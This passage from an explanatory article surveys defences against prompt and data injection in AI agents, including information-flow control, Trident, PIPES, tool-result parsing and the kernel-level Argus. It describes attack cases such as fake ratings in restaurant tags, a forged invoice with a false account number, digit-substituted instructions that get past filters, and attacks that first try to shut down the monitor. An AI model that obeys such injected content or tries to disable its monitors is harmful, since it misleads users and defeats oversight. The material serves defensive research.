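The variables are meant to keep the agent useful. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, without them the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive. For example, after reading one stranger's email, the travel assistant might be unable to send any mail for the rest of the task.

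With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks, so hiding text alone is not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when it used GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without them, it completed 6.3% fewer because the extra machinery made the work harder.

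Information-flow control has the most difficulty when the text an agent reads determines what it does next, as in "deal with the requests in this email". *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that such control is likely to block many harmless operations on sensitive data. The number blocked depends on how designers divide work among agents, and giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents can reduce it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another remedy, endorsement, which lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for one defined purpose. Each endorsement needs a limit because it reopens a channel.

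*Trident* (2026) describes a system that puts a number on that limit. Its planning model never reads untrusted text and learns about it only through answers with a fixed set of possible values. A separate program counts the bits of information in those answers, β, and in signals such as a failed query, σ. If everything else stays the same, an attacker who controls the text can choose among at most

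2^(β + σ)

sequences of visible actions. Three yes-or-no answers and one signal that a query has failed or succeeded make four bits, so the attacker has at most 16 sequences to choose from. One of the 16 could still be harmful, although every action in it must obey a policy that an administrator wrote beforehand.

Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of 45 tasks that require the agent to read untrusted text, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that Trident referred to them.

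### Screening results before the agent reads them

Another approach is to remove suspicious content from a tool's result and let the agent read the rest. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to order from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 claims in its description tags that the platform rates it 4.9. The tags contain no instruction, but they persuade the agent to choose that restaurant over one rated 4.5.

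PIPES divides a result into parts and has a language model check whether each part contains the kind of content it should and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. A restaurant's tags, for instance, should describe its food, not report a platform rating, and any rating they do give can be checked against the platform's own rating field. For open-ended text such as email, PIPES infers the expected content from the task so far. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the email should contain a code and come from GitHub. In the tests, PIPES removed any part that failed either check.

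The attacker in these tests was a program that had ten attempts per case and could read the defence's reasoning after each failure. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PIPES reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% (four successes in 195 cases). With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate fell from 21.6% to 1.1%. The agents also completed slightly more harmless tasks with PIPES than without it.

Having a model review each of the agent's actions before it ran was less effective against false facts. In the three sets of tasks based on VitaBench, the reviewing model still allowed an average of 38.6% of attacks on Gemma. An action based on a false fact can look reasonable, such as ordering from the restaurant with the best rating when that rating is fake.

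Tool-result parsing removes much more. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) ask the model before each tool call what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. The model then extracts only that data from the result. An agent that needs an email address receives the address but not the comments stored beside it. When the agent needs a long passage, a second check tests whether the passage triggers a tool call when a model reads it. If it does, the model removes the words responsible.

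The table shows results for the two checks together in AgentDojo. The attack columns cover the strongest of three fixed attacks:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, without and with parsing | Attacks that succeeded, without and with parsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% / 48.5% | 26.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% / 28.9% | 22.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% / 45.4% | 29.8% / 0.1% |

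The number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed fell by almost half. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence, which made them easier to stop than those in the PIPES tests.

### Limits enforced by the operating system

An agent that runs commands on a computer has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, use this to limit what an agent can do, whatever its model decides. Their system, Argus, works in five steps:

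1. It reads the user's request and lists the files and websites that the request names, along with what the agent may do to each.
2. It pauses any operation that could have effects outside the task, such as sending data, changing files outside the working folder or deleting files that existed before the session.
3. It allows the operation if it matches the list or a set of standard permissions. Otherwise, a separate model judges whether the task needs it.
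4. If the answer is no, Argus stops only the process responsible. The agent learns that its command failed and can try another way.
5. After ten such stops, it ends the session.

The limit of ten resembles the retry count in the medical guide. Argus also tracks processes that have read passwords or keys, and restricts where they can send data.

Kashyap and colleagues tested 126 attack scenarios five times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. Their published totals for agents without Argus leave out 15 scenarios in which the attacker tries to shut down the monitor first. The table includes them:

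| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 61.9% | 37.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |

False alarms rarely ruined a task, because the agent could continue. Task completion fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. With GPT-5.1, attacks succeeded in 45.2% of scenarios under CaMeL, the system that separates planning from outside text, and in 38.9% under Argus. The agent completed 77.0% of its tasks under CaMeL and 98.2% under Argus.

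Argus did best when an attack required unusual operations, such as running a new program. It did much worse against attacks through web pages, files and search results, which use the same operations as ordinary work. For every model except Claude Opus 4.7, between 53% and 80% of those attacks still succeeded.

### One forged invoice

Suppose the travel assistant can also make payments, and the user asks it to pay the workshop fee on the invoice the organiser emailed. An attacker sends a copy of the invoice with a different account number and a note that the bank details have changed. This is agent data injection, because the user did ask for a payment and only the account number is false. In a harder version, the attacker has broken into the organiser's mailbox and sends the invoice from there.

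The table applies each measure's rules to this case. Nobody has run the comparison as an experiment.

| Measure | Invoice from a stranger's address | Invoice from the organiser's mailbox | Legitimate task it may also block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control that requires a trusted account number | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | Paying a new supplier whose account number appears only on its invoice |
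| Trident, with a list of approved suppliers | Stops the payment to the false account | Stops the payment to the false account | Paying anyone who is not on the list |
| PIPES | Probably removes the invoice | Lets it through | Paying an invoice that the organiser's accountant sends |
| Tool-result parsing | Lets it through | Lets it through | Doing what an email asks, when the user wants that |
| Operating-system enforcement | Lets it through | Lets it through | Uploading a form to a website that the user did not name |

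Information-flow control works in both versions because the account number comes from an email, and the policy does not accept email as a source for account numbers. A policy that trusted all mail from the organiser would fail in the harder version.

*Trident* describes a similar case, in which a caterer's email contains false bank details. An administrator's rule permits one payment of at most $5,000 to a supplier on file. The email can influence which supplier the agent pays, but the account number comes from the company's own records. No trusted record states the correct amount, so an inflated bill within the limit could still go through unless the user sets a lower limit. If the supplier is not on file, the user cannot override the rule by approving the payment.

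Under PIPES, the expected source of an invoice would be the organiser, so a stranger's address should count against the message. But a false account number sent from the organiser's real mailbox has the expected format and source. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that such a value can pass unless more trusted information contradicts it. PIPES might detect the conflict if the assistant had already retrieved the organiser's account from the company's records.

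Parsing would not catch the false account number in the forged invoice, because it extracts an account number and an amount, and the invoice supplies both in the correct format. Yu and colleagues describe the same gap with an example in which an injected message gives a false email address for the doctor the user wants to pay. Parsing would still remove an extra command in the invoice, such as an order to forward the guest list. AttriGuard would probably miss the false account number too.

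Argus monitors connections and files, but the assistant contacts the right bank and uses its payment service normally. Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations. Argus could stop a different attack, in which a program hidden in the attachment uploads the user's passwords.

The simplest addition is a fixed rule on the payment tool that holds every payment to a new account until the user approves it. LivePI's two-layer defence uses similar rules. The approval request should show where the account number came from, because otherwise the user may just confirm the attacker's claim. Maloyan and Namiot propose provenance gates to address a related problem with text that the agent has saved from an earlier session.

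### The dispute over architecture and training

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the model itself. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that an agent should treat its model as an operating system treats a user, who may be deceived at any time. They think making models resist all manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future, so the software around the model has to stay secure even when the model fails.

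The strongest support for this view is that some outside limits come with proofs. *Trident* gives computer-checked proofs that do not assume any language model behaves correctly. Filters that look for suspicious wording have no such guarantee. Kashyap and colleagues cite tests in which replacing letters with digits got instructions past commercial filters up to 100% of the time, and the target model still followed them.

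Better models have not always helped either. Pirch and colleagues attacked an agent called IronClaw through malicious add-ons and messages from other users. When they repeated the attacks with Gemini-2.5 and GPT-5.5 in place of the original model, most still worked.

Supporters of training and layered safeguards can point to how quickly attack success rates have fallen. OpenAI reports 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, and the best model on PromptArmor's leaderboard has a rate of 2.4%. The Argus results also support them, since Claude Opus 4.7 without Argus (19.0%) was safer than GPT-5.1 with it (38.9%). Training does not require a list of channels, and it can improve choices that no rule forbids, such as which of two permitted products to recommend.

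Outside enforcement often has gaps. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents, and none of the agents stopped them all. OpenClaw failed against all 16, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper, failed against 11. One of OpenClaw's security checks missed a dangerous command if the command's opening bracket was on the next line.

Pirch and colleagues answer that these are mostly failures to apply known techniques thoroughly, and that proper sandboxing blocked the attacks it covered. Training also leaves gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted most kinds of attack in the Argus tests, but without Argus it failed in all 15 scenarios that began with an attempt to shut down the monitor.

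The counterargument is that a proof guarantees only what the policy specifies. *Trident* assumes that the administrator has correctly identified which sources to trust. If an attacker can edit the supplier list, the system will follow the policy and still pay the wrong account. A strict policy can also make an agent much less useful, as Choi and colleagues found with the strict version of CaMeL.

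Outside limits make the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse and easy to write rules for, such as payments. There is often no rule to enforce for matters of judgement, such as whether a summary is fair, so much depends on the model. Outside limits and the model's own judgement also work together. Claude Opus 4.7 with Argus had no failures in 126 scenarios, which rules out a failure rate above about 2.4% for attacks of the same kind.

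### Accidental distractors

Many of these measures depend on who wrote a piece of text, so they help little when the source is honest. Information-flow control would probably label the user's own travel note from last year as trusted, so the assistant could still copy its outdated address. It would usually label the date and the order of a list as trusted too. Information-flow control does help when a distractor leads to a forbidden action. For example, if the organiser's email asks the reader to book a hotel, a policy can block the booking whether or not the organiser is honest.

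Operating-system enforcement also doesn't depend on why an agent takes an action. Argus would pause the deletion of an old file whether an attacker requested it or the agent misread a folder name. But it lets an agent change any file in its working folder, so the assistant could still overwrite an older note in Trips.

Screening is better suited to irrelevant content, at least in principle. Parsing would remove the cookie notice and the banner about scarce rooms before the assistant read them. However, Yu and colleagues' agents completed fewer harmless tasks with parsing, so losing or misreading useful data did more harm than removing clutter did good. AgentDojo tests injections, and the balance could differ in a cluttered workspace. PIPES might remove an unrelated reminder because it does not fit the task. The small rise in completed tasks is weak evidence of this, since one task in the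 smaller test sets changes the average by 0.8 points.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a condition called judgement integrity, which requires an agent's decision to stay the same whenever only task-irrelevant content changes. This condition would cover accidents as well as attacks. None of the measures above enforces it, but testers can look for violations with paired runs.

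Armstrong's inverted channel suggests one way to check for these channels during operation. An agent could make an important choice twice, with the options listed in opposite orders, and consult the user if the results differ. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents ran the counterfeit program almost only when it was listed first, so reversing the list would usually have changed their choice. The second run doubles the computation needed for the decision. This check would not catch the forged invoice, because both runs would read the same false account number.
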